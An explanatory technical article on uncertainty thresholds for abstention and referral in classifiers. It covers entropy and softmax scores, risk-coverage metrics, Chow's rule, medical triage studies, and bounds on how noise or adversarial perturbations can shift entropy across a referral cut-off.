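# How well uncertainty thresholds for abstention and referral hold up when inputs are noisy or attacked

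## How a classifier hands uncertain cases to a person

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, divides work between an automatic classifier and human reviewers. The classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes and gives it an uncertainty score, a single number that should be higher when the assignment is more likely to be wrong. The system abstains when the score is above a chosen cut-off, meaning it gives no automatic answer. If a named person then takes over the case, the abstention is a referral. The idea goes back to early pattern recognition, when Chow (1957) sought the best possible system for reading characters and weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately. Medical triage is an obvious use today, since a network can read every scan a hospital produces and clinicians cannot look at all of them twice.

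Chow assumed the statistics of the noise were known. A hospital cannot assume this, because scanners age, patients move, a clinic buys a different camera, and a person with money at stake could alter an image on purpose. A cut-off that worked on last year's images stays safe only if such changes affect the uncertainty score in particular ways, and much of the research on the subject tries to find out when they do.

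### From class scores to an uncertainty score

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has the classes harmless mole, atypical mole and melanoma, and produces logits of 3.81, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 45, 4 and 1, which sum to about 50, so the softmax probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the classifier's answer is "harmless mole".

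The cheapest uncertainty score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, here 0.10. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, call the maximum softmax probability arguably the most popular choice. (Most papers work with confidence rather than uncertainty and abstain when it is too low. Reversing the sign changes nothing of substance.)

Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

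H = −Σ p ln p

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For the mole above, the three terms are 0.095, 0.202 and 0.078, which sum to about 0.375 nats. A harder case with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats, which is close to the three-class maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Entropy reaches that maximum when all three classes are equally probable and is zero when one class has all the probability.

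Entropy and maximum probability always rank cases in the same order when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are three or more. For example, a case with class probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a lower maximum probability than one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so it is referred sooner under maximum probability. But its entropy is also lower (0.69 against 0.95), so it is referred later under entropy. A service that switches scores will therefore refer different patients even if it keeps the referral rate the same.

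Entropy can also be high because the image is ambiguous or because the network has learned too little about images of that sort. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain how mutual information separates the two causes. Calculating it requires several predictions for the same image. Engineers can get these from an ensemble of separately trained networks, or by running the image repeatedly through one network with dropout left on. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. The mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, called the predictive entropy, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

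If two passes over a two-class problem give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a predictive entropy of 0.69. Each pass has an entropy of only 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 0.69, but the mutual information is zero because the passes agree. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. Smith and Gal point out that an ordinary attack tends to lower the predictive entropy by raising the probability of a wrong class, and that a low predictive entropy forces the mutual information to be low too.

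Running a network several times with dropout does not guarantee a better uncertainty score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared the maximum softmax probability with the variance over dropout passes. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the network answered only the 60% of images rated most certain by each score. Its error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout. On two smaller benchmarks, the scores performed almost identically.

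*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A standard network models how probable each class is given the input, not how probable the input is, so its softmax output suits ambiguity rejection but is a less reliable sign of novelty. The survey lists broken sensors and adversarial examples among the sources of novelty, and softmax entropy may or may not rise for these inputs.

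### Measuring what a threshold does

A classifier refers a case to a person if the case's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, τ. For example, one that would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong might refer 200 cases, including 70 of those errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered automatically | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Referred to a person | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

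Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and refers 200 cases to a person, including 70 of the errors. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among those answers, is 30/800 = 3.75%, down from 10% without referral. The 30 remaining errors are silent, because no person reviews them, and the other 130 referrals take up reviewers' time needlessly. Referring 200 cases at random would have caught about 20 errors and left the selective risk at about 10%. A perfect confidence score would have put all 100 errors among the 200 referrals, reducing the selective risk to zero. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as a benchmark. For a classifier with accuracy a, perfect ordering allows no errors up to a coverage of a, and beyond that the best possible accuracy at coverage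 c is a/c. The selective classification gap is the difference in accuracy between the ideal and the real classifier at the same coverage, here 3.75 percentage points.

Moving τ trades coverage against risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% at full coverage, 2.6% at 90% coverage and 0.9% at 79%. Risk does not always fall steadily as coverage decreases. Cattelan and Silva show a curve for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate ImageNet classifier, that never gets below 5% risk and rises again at low coverage, because some of the errors have the highest confidence of all. No threshold on that confidence score could achieve a 2% error rate. The score was the problem, because rescaling the logits and tuning the confidence measure, without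 retraining the network, brought the error rate down to 2% at 55% coverage.

Researchers who compare scores usually want one number for the whole risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that AURC is the expected risk if coverage is picked uniformly at random. Clinics do not pick coverage this way. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC weights high-confidence errors very heavily, because selective risk divides by the number of answered cases, which is small at low coverage. Among 1,000 ranked cases, an error in the most confident position adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in position 500.

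Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the silent errors by all cases instead, which gives 30/1,000 = 3% in the example, and averages that quantity over coverages. The same two errors then differ by a factor of two. AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, lower is better, and it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is accuracy, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. At 90% accuracy, a random score (AUROC 0.5) gives 0.05 and a perfect one gives 0.005. An AUROC of 0.85 gives 0.0185, which means that just under 2% of all cases end as silent errors, averaged over thresholds.

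When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of dropout passes had a better AURC than a method with both higher accuracy and better ranking. A handful of confident errors caused this result, all on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. For someone setting one threshold, though, either summary is a poor substitute for reading the curve at the coverage the reviewers can support, because two curves can cross, and the score with the better average is then worse at some coverages.

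### Where to put the cut-off: Chow's rule

If errors and reviews have known costs, the cut-off follows from comparing them. Let an error cost C_e and a review C_r, and suppose for now that the softmax probabilities are correct. An automatic answer then has an expected cost of (1 − p_max) · C_e, where p_max is the largest class probability. Chow's rule is to refer the case when that exceeds C_r, in other words when

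1 − p_max > C_r / C_e

If an error costs five times as much as a review, the ratio of review cost to error cost is 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when p_max is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to point out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both exceed it.

Medical errors are rarely equally harmful, so the general form of the rule multiplies the probability of each possible mistake by its own loss. For the mole with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, suppose a review has a loss of 1, a missed melanoma 50 and any other error 5. Answering "harmless mole" then has an expected loss of 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.4. The other two answers have higher expected losses and a review has a lower one, so the case should go to a person. If every error had a loss of 5, the expected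 loss would be 0.5 and the classifier should answer. The entropy is 0.375 nats in both cases because it doesn't depend on which class the remaining probability belongs to, so a threshold on entropy alone cannot distinguish them.

Entropy can also refer the wrong case first when all errors are equally serious. If the probabilities are right, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is wrong half the time and one of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) only 40% of the time, yet ranking by entropy refers the second before the first. Maximum probability is the optimal score under those conditions. Choosing entropy instead requires evidence that it works better with the imperfect probabilities that real networks produce.

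Many services cannot put a number on the harm of a missed diagnosis. They can instead fix a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that these two formulations and the one that puts a number on harm all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to refer cases whose expected harm from error is above a cut-off. The formulations differ only in how they find the cut-off. Cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random draw to decide whether to refer them.

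Chow's rule uses a single threshold and assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when these probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better than the single threshold on images from several remote-sensing instruments.

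### Ranking and calibration

How much error in the probabilities is acceptable depends on how the threshold is used. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two matched closely for a much older five-layer design. To compute the paper's main measure, expected calibration error, predictions are grouped into bins by confidence. The error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

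Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every case a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but useless for referral, because its scores don't separate errors from correct answers. If a classifier instead gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every error, it is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two values would catch every mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv noted in 2017 that a threshold needs only the order of the scores, and Franc and colleagues stated formally that a score is good enough if it preserves the ordering of cases by expected cost.

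A score must be calibrated if it is used to estimate the chance of error, as in Chow's rule. Suppose the network's score is 0.90 but only 75% of answers with that score are right. With a cost ratio of 0.2, the rule accepts the answer because the score implies a 0.10 chance of error. The true chance is 0.25, so the case should go to a reviewer. Choosing τ from a risk-coverage curve on labelled cases avoids this mistake, but it relies on later inputs resembling those cases.

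The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T. Engineers fit T on labelled data kept out of training. With T = 2, the mole's probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Temperature scaling can improve calibration a great deal but do little for referral because, as Rabanser and Papernot explain, any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same cases accepted at a given coverage. It can reorder a few cases when there are more than two classes, but in their CIFAR-100 experiments it lowered the calibration error and left the gap to perfect ordering largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder cases, narrowed the gap the most. If τ stays the same after temperature scaling, coverage can change, and with it which cases are referred. With T = 2, the mole's entropy rises from 0.375 to 0.82 nats, so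 a classifier with τ fixed at 0.6 now refers a case it used to accept.

### Random corruption and deliberate attack

An input perturbation is any change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Random corruption, such as sensor noise or motion blur, arises independently of the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to alter the classifier's output in a chosen way.

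An attacker can shift a classifier's score much further than random noise can with pixel changes of the same size. For example, suppose a score adds up 50,176 pixels (a 224 × 224 greyscale image), each with a weight of plus or minus one. If every pixel moves up or down at random by a small amount, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical shift in the score grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of the weight avoids this cancellation and shifts the score 224 times as far. Real networks are not linear, but Smith and Gal mention a roughly linear response to the input as one of the proposed explanations for adversarial examples. A threshold can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker who changes the pixels by the same amount.

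Researchers usually state that budget as an ε-ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The most common measure of distance is the maximum norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. On a scale of 256 grey levels, ε = 4/255 permits a change of up to four levels per pixel. The Euclidean norm instead limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels.

Gradient attacks use the network's own derivatives to find the worst direction. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, set it out, the attacker computes how the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each pixel and takes a single step of size ε:

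x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. If a step takes the image outside the ε-ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM but needs more computation.

Both need white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, perhaps just the predicted label. Such an attacker can still compute the perturbation on substitute models and rely on it transferring to the target. Attackers can also target entropy instead of the label, since entropy has a gradient too. Someone who wants a wrong diagnosis to escape review has good reason to lower the entropy.

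## Choosing a score and a threshold for medical referral

Researchers usually set a medical referral threshold on clean validation data, meaning labelled cases that come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. They pick an uncertainty score, sort the validation cases by it and choose the threshold τ to meet a review budget, a maximum selective risk or a minimum sensitivity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy.

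### Three targets for τ

If a clinic can review 20% of its cases, it can set τ at the score that only the most uncertain 20% of validation cases exceed. This requires scores but no diagnoses, so the clinic can use its own recent images before anyone has labelled them. It then knows roughly how many cases it will review, but not how many errors will remain. If the score ranks errors badly, the other 80% of cases will contain many mistakes that the clinic cannot detect from the scores alone.

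A clinic can instead set a maximum selective risk, which fixes the error rate it will tolerate, and accept whatever workload follows. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for trustworthy prediction of long-term outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* (Martín Vicario, Rodríguez Salas and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with 220 stroke patients who had had a clot removed through a catheter. The network predicts whether each patient will have a good outcome after three months, and repeated dropout passes provide an uncertainty score. The physician chooses the threshold τ according to the accuracy he or she requires.

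| τ | Patients answered automatically | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 220 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 156 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 128 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 107 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 100% |

A physician who tolerates 10% errors gets an automatic prediction for 128 patients, and one who tolerates 5% gets it for 107. The main advantage of a risk target is that doctors can meaningfully discuss numbers like these. The bottom row has no errors in 43 patients, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 7% (3/43, the usual approximate 95% upper limit for a sample without errors). The physician would also be choosing a row using the same patients who supplied the accuracy figures, which tends to make the chosen row look better than it is.

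A minimum sensitivity limits only missed disease, whereas a risk target counts all errors equally. The clinic sorts the validation cases from most to least certain, recalculates sensitivity as it adds each case, and sets τ where sensitivity first drops below, say, 98%. This target most closely matches the main concern in triage, which is missing disease. But estimating such a high sensitivity requires many validation cases with disease, and the target doesn't limit false alarms or reviewers' time.

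### Diabetic retinopathy

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) presented an early large-scale demonstration on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. The researchers trained a network on 35,126 retinal photographs from a public competition and tested it on another 53,576. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4, and about 73% had grade 0. The network had to separate grade 0 from the rest.

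Leibig and colleagues averaged the outputs of many dropout passes to get the prediction and used the standard deviation of those outputs as the uncertainty score. Like mutual information, the standard deviation is zero if every pass gives a photograph a 50% probability of disease, so that photograph would not be referred if the threshold were set on this score.

When the researchers set aside the most uncertain 20% of photographs, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside a random 20%. At these rates, 1,000 photographs would produce about 130 errors without referral. Referring the 200 most uncertain would leave at most 80 errors among the 800 automatic answers, so reviewers would see at least 50 errors and up to 150 correct predictions. The improvement is modest, and more than half of the errors may still go unreviewed.

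They also measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), here the probability that a diseased photograph gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. Referring 20% of cases raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.908, and from 0.936 to 0.956 on Messidor, a collection of 1,200 photographs that they had not used for training. In several settings the system exceeded the British screening programme's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity while referring no more than 20% of cases.

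An uncertainty score from the ordinary softmax output did not give consistent gains in these tests, but Geifman and El-Yaniv found that it did better than dropout on ImageNet. The better score seems to depend on the task and the network, so a clinic has to compare scores on its own validation cases.

### Brain tumours and skin lesions

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used predictive entropy with a model that sorts brain magnetic resonance images into three tumour types and a "no tumour" class. The entropy, computed from 20 dropout passes per image, is in bits, so its maximum for four classes is 2.

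An earlier version of the project reached 98.9% accuracy, but nearly half of the 7,200 public images belonged to groups of near-duplicates, and a random split had put images from the same group in both the training and test data. After Sharma kept each group on one side of the split, accuracy was 96.2% for one network design and 96.4% for another. Setting aside the most uncertain 5% of images raised accuracy to about 98.0% for both.

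The test set had 1,112 images, so referring 5% means about 56 referrals. These include roughly 20 of the network's 40 or so errors, and the other 20 are not referred. Catching that many errors in 56 reviews is efficient, but a patient whose tumour the network gets wrong has only about an even chance that a radiologist sees the scan.

Sharma trained each design five times from different random starting points. For ResNet-50, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.7%, but AURC ranged from 0.0027 to 0.0204. Traub and colleagues' criticism of AURC implies that a few very confident errors can cause much of such a difference. Even so, networks with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how well they supported referral, so a team that retrains its network should redraw the risk-coverage curve before reusing an old threshold. Sharma reports coverage levels but no value of τ, so a hospital would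 have to find its own.

For skin lesions, Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, used an evidential score. Instead of softmax probabilities, their network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. With K classes, the uncertainty is

u = K / (K + total evidence)

With two classes and no evidence, u is 1. With 18 units of evidence, u is 2/(18 + 2) = 0.1, even if the evidence is split evenly between the classes, which makes their predicted probabilities equal. So u measures the lack of evidence, and a lesion that looks equally like two familiar classes can get a low u.

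The network combined each image with the patient's age, sex and lesion site to decide whether the lesion needed a biopsy. In 1,954 of the 10,010 records, it did. Accuracy was 92.4% with no referral, 95.1% with the most uncertain 10% of cases referred and 98.2% with the most uncertain 20% referred. No dermatologist took part in the simulation, which removed the referred cases and recalculated accuracy on the rest.

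### A separate threshold for each organ or finding

A radiotherapy study illustrates the sensitivity target. In online adaptive treatment, clinicians check the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs while the patient lies on the treatment couch, so time is short. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, trained a network to label each outline, slice by slice, as acceptable or in need of revision. The dangerous error is accepting a bad outline. They scored uncertainty as the entropy over 30 dropout passes, scaled from 0 to 1.

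They plotted sensitivity against uncertainty for each organ, using 31 validation patients, and set the threshold τ where sensitivity fell to 98%. The thresholds ranged from 0.77 for the bladder to 1.00 for the urethra, which met the target without any referrals. They carried over well to 31 new patients at the same hospital. Sensitivity among the outlines accepted automatically was between 97.9% and 98.6% for every organ, and at most 9% of any organ's outlines were sent for review.

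The prostate is the target of the treatment, and a bad outline there does more harm. With the prostate threshold at 0.92, the network referred only outlines to which it gave a probability between about one third and two thirds. These made up 3.2% of slices, and sensitivity was 98.6%. To reach 100% sensitivity on the validation patients, Yan and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.11, so that the network referred every outline unless it was more than 98% sure of its answer. On the test patients, this threshold also caught every flawed outline, but it sent 33.9% of slices to review. Catching the last 1.4% of flawed outlines therefore took about ten times as many reviews. The test contained only 301 flawed prostate slices, so the true miss rate could still be 1% or slightly more.

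The flawed outlines were also artificial, made by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening approved outlines by about two pixels. Half of the test outlines were flawed. A clinic would presumably see a smaller share of bad outlines and more varied mistakes, so both the sensitivity and the workload could differ.

Chest X-rays pose a similar problem because one image can show several findings at once. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, computed a separate entropy for each of four findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so its entropy can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. To set τ, they tried cut-offs between the 75th and 95th percentiles of the entropies of correctly classified cases. They chose the one with the best AUC on the cases that weren't referred, provided that the referral rate stayed below a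 cap, by default 25%.

The results varied greatly between image collections. The table gives results for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

| Collection and finding | τ | Referred | AUC before referral | AUC after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 0.69 | 3.0% | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR, consolidation | 0.69 | 1.7% | 82.9 | 83.0 |
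| NIH ChestX-ray14, effusion | 0.64 | 45.7% | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, consolidation | 0.65 | 43.0% | 73.3 | 68.0 |

On the NIH images, all four findings had referral rates above 25%, and AUC worsened for three of them. Reviewers would have made at least 43% of the consolidation decisions, and the network would have ranked the remaining cases less well than the full set. Aperstein and colleagues attribute this to the distinct characteristics of the NIH data. Part of the difference in workload comes from τ itself. Entropy is nearly flat close to its maximum, so a small change in a high threshold can change whether many patients are referred. A threshold of 0.69 refers only cases with probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54, while 0.65 refers those between about 0.35 and 0.65.

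An image goes to an expert only if the network is uncertain about all four findings. A confident "no" for an enlarged heart is enough to keep the image out of the queue, even if the network is uncertain about consolidation, so the system has to show clinicians which findings it left undecided.

### Errors that a threshold cannot reach

Some wrong answers have the lowest possible uncertainty, so no value of τ will separate them from the right ones. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks for each diagnosis and measured uncertainty by the entropy of their votes, which is zero when all 50 agree. For detecting heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries, even the strictest threshold referred only 60% of patients. The networks were unanimous about the other 40%, so the threshold could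 not catch any errors in that group. On a second task, predicting from structured records whether patients had other illnesses, the networks made so many wrong diagnoses with high confidence that the researchers considered the entropy threshold inapplicable.

The alternative was another network that takes the 50 outputs and two entropy scores and learns either to give a diagnosis or to defer. On the second task, it raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are right, from 0.70 to 0.82 while deferring 49% of patients. For heart attacks, it was hardly better than the plain threshold. It deferred 49% of patients to reach an F1 score of 0.90, while the threshold deferred 51%. The extra network seems useful mainly where confident errors are common.

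*DEGRE* applies a similar idea to medical images, training a small network to tell right from wrong predictions using an ensemble's average confidence and the disagreement within it. Across twelve sets of medical images, this reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. Learning a score can also fail completely. Sharma first tried adding an extra output to the brain-tumour network and training it to predict confidence, but within a few passes through the training data it gave almost the same value for every image, whether the prediction was right or wrong. A learned rule is also based only on the kinds of error in its training data, so it depends at least as much as a simple threshold on later cases being similar to that data.

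### Semantic entropy in a diagnostic language model

Language models answer in free text, so there is no fixed list of classes over which to compute entropy. Semantic entropy solves this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a diagnostic system made of several language-model agents. One agent questions the patient until it has covered eight standard aspects of the symptoms, such as onset and severity. The system then samples five sets of possible diagnoses, and another model groups equivalent names, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1.

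If the score is above τ = 0.5, the system flags the case for closer checking by a supervisor, which is a language-model agent. The supervisor can send the diagnosis back for up to three revisions, but a clinician may never see it.

The effect of τ = 0.5 depends on how many diagnoses each sample names. If each of five samples names one diagnosis and four agree, the score is already 0.72, so the threshold in effect requires unanimity. Five samples that agree on one wrong diagnosis score zero and pass. If all five samples name the same two diagnoses, each diagnosis has half of the labels, and the formula gives the maximum score of 1 even though the samples agree perfectly. The score therefore mixes disagreement between samples with the length of the list, and doctors often have good reason to list several possibilities.

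In 150 simulated cases, the full system found the right diagnosis 49.3% of the time, against 38.0% for a version without the symptom checklist or the entropy check. The full system got credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the set pooled from its five samples, while the simpler version had only one sample, so some of the gain may come from having more guesses. These results do not validate 0.5 as a cut-off, and a service would have to derive its own from labelled cases, as with images.

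### Why missed disease needs a separate count

Most of these results are accuracies on the cases the classifier kept. Accuracy counts missed disease and false alarms together, so it can rise while the dangerous errors, the missed disease, remain. If 2% of patients have cancer, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate.

The skin-lesion simulation leaves this question open. Without referral, Mahin and Li's network missed 149 of the 1,954 lesions that needed a biopsy. With 20% of cases referred, its accuracy on the other 8,008 was 98.2%, or about 144 errors. Those errors could all be needless biopsies, or nearly all be missed cancers and other suspicious lesions, without changing the accuracy. The average uncertainty was 0.65 for wrong predictions and 0.12 for right ones, which is somewhat encouraging. But Mahin and Li do not report how many of the 149 missed lesions stayed below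 the referral threshold, which a dermatologist would need to know.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on endoscopy images of the digestive tract at one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images at other resolutions. When they kept only the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the networks missed nearly four in ten of the diseased images they answered. These figures imply about 220 errors in 1,480 answered images, and just over 200 of those errors were missed disease, which can't be seen from the accuracy alone.

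The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Those 200 or so misses are 39% of the diseased images that the networks answered, but only about 8% of all the diseased images in the test, because most of the others went to review. The first figure measures how reliable the automatic answers are, and the second measures how much disease the whole service misses if reviewers make no mistakes. A service could lower the second figure by referring nearly everything, so it should report both figures with the referral rate.

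Referral can also change the mix of patients that remains. In a second test, Martín Vicario and colleagues had their network predict death within three months. Survivors were the large majority and had lower uncertainty on average, so the threshold kept many survivors who were easy to classify, which raised the accuracy. At τ = 0.4, accuracy among the remaining patients was 90%, but the average of sensitivity and specificity was only 78%.

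### Inputs that the studies did not test

All of these thresholds assume that later cases resemble the ones used to set them. Sharma planned to test the deferral rule on unfamiliar images but had none, and writes that the rule was tested "never against genuinely atypical or degraded input". The public brain scans came without patient identifiers, so slices from the same patient may be in both the training and the test data. If so, even the result on clean images could be too favourable.

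Mahin and Li expect an unfamiliar camera or skin type to produce little evidence and therefore a high uncertainty score, but they offer this as theory and call for trials on outside data. Yan and colleagues tested their thresholds on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Leibig and colleagues used a second collection of photographs and their gains held up there, but they found that the score's response to unfamiliar images depended on the task. None of these four studies fixed τ on clean images and then measured how many errors scored below it as the same images became noisier or more blurred.

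## When a changed input changes the referral decision

A noisy or altered image changes the referral decision only if it moves the uncertainty score across the threshold τ. Setting τ therefore requires knowing how far the score can move and how close each case's score is to τ. For entropy, the size of the movement has an exact upper limit for a given change in the class probabilities. The direction is harder to predict, and the safety of a threshold depends on several assumptions about it.

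### How far entropy can move

Suppose a change to an image moves the classifier's entropy by at most e. The referral decision can then change only if the entropy on the clean image is within e of the threshold τ. If the clean entropy is further below τ, the classifier answers both times, and if it is further above, a person reviews the case both times. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses this condition to motivate a training method intended to keep uncertainty scores reliable under attack.

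Engineers can get a value for e from δ, the amount of probability that moves between classes. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For C classes with probabilities p before the change and q after it,

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ δ ln(C − 1) + h(δ)

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ.

Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof. The proof uses one class drawn at random from p and another from q, with the draws linked so that they agree as often as possible and disagree with probability δ. The two entropies can differ by no more than the uncertainty that remains about one draw once the other is known. Uncertainty about whether the draws disagree contributes at most h(δ). With probability δ they do disagree, and the unknown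 draw is then one of the C − 1 other classes, which contributes at most δ ln(C − 1).

With five classes and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.069 + 0.199 = 0.268 nats. No smaller limit would work for every case, because if a classifier gives one class a probability of 1 and a perturbation spreads 5% of it evenly over the other four, entropy rises from zero to the full 0.268 nats. With τ = 0.5, a change of this size can't push a case at 0.2 nats over the threshold, but it may push a case at 0.3 over. Moving even 1% of the probability can change entropy by 0.07 nats. An engineer who knows only an upper limit on δ can use that in the formula, as long as it is no more than 1 − 1/C, or 0.8 for five classes.

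Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, so a real classifier can approach this worst case but not reach it. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logit moves by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.22, and at most about 5% of the probability can move. Sason also proves a tighter bound for changes that at most double or halve any probability. For five classes and δ = 0.05, it lowers the limit from 0.268 to 0.199 nats.

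Engineers can do better still by using the probabilities of the specific case. *Maximum and minimum entropy states yielding local continuity bounds* (Hanson and Datta, 2017) shows how to construct the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy distributions within a distance δ of a given distribution. The result is for quantum states, which include ordinary probabilities as a special case. Moving probability from the largest class to the smallest raises entropy as much as possible, and the reverse lowers it as much as possible.

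The mole from earlier has probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.375 nats. With δ = 0.05, its entropy can range from 0.199 nats, at (0.95, 0.05, 0), to 0.526 nats, at (0.85, 0.08, 0.07). The general bound for three classes allows a change of 0.233 nats, which would put the entropy as high as 0.608. If τ is 0.6, the calculation for this mole rules out a referral, even though the general bound allows entropy above the threshold.

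The diagnosis can change even when the referral decision does not. The probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) have the same entropy, although the first means "harmless mole" and the second "melanoma". The diagnosis stays the same if the gap between the two largest probabilities is more than 2δ, because no single probability can change by more than δ. For the mole, the gap is 0.82, so moving 5% of the probability (δ = 0.05) cannot change the diagnosis.

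All of this assumes a limit on δ or on the logits, but a clinic knows at best how much the pixels changed. For some networks, certification methods can compute such a limit from the size of the pixel change. Without that limit, testers can measure how far the probabilities move on the noisy images they try, but other images could move them further.

### A two-class case with random noise

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on z, the disease logit minus the other logit. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and entropy depends only on the absolute value of z. With τ = 0.5 nats, the classifier refers a case when z lies between −1.386 and 1.386, which corresponds to a probability of disease between 0.2 and 0.8.

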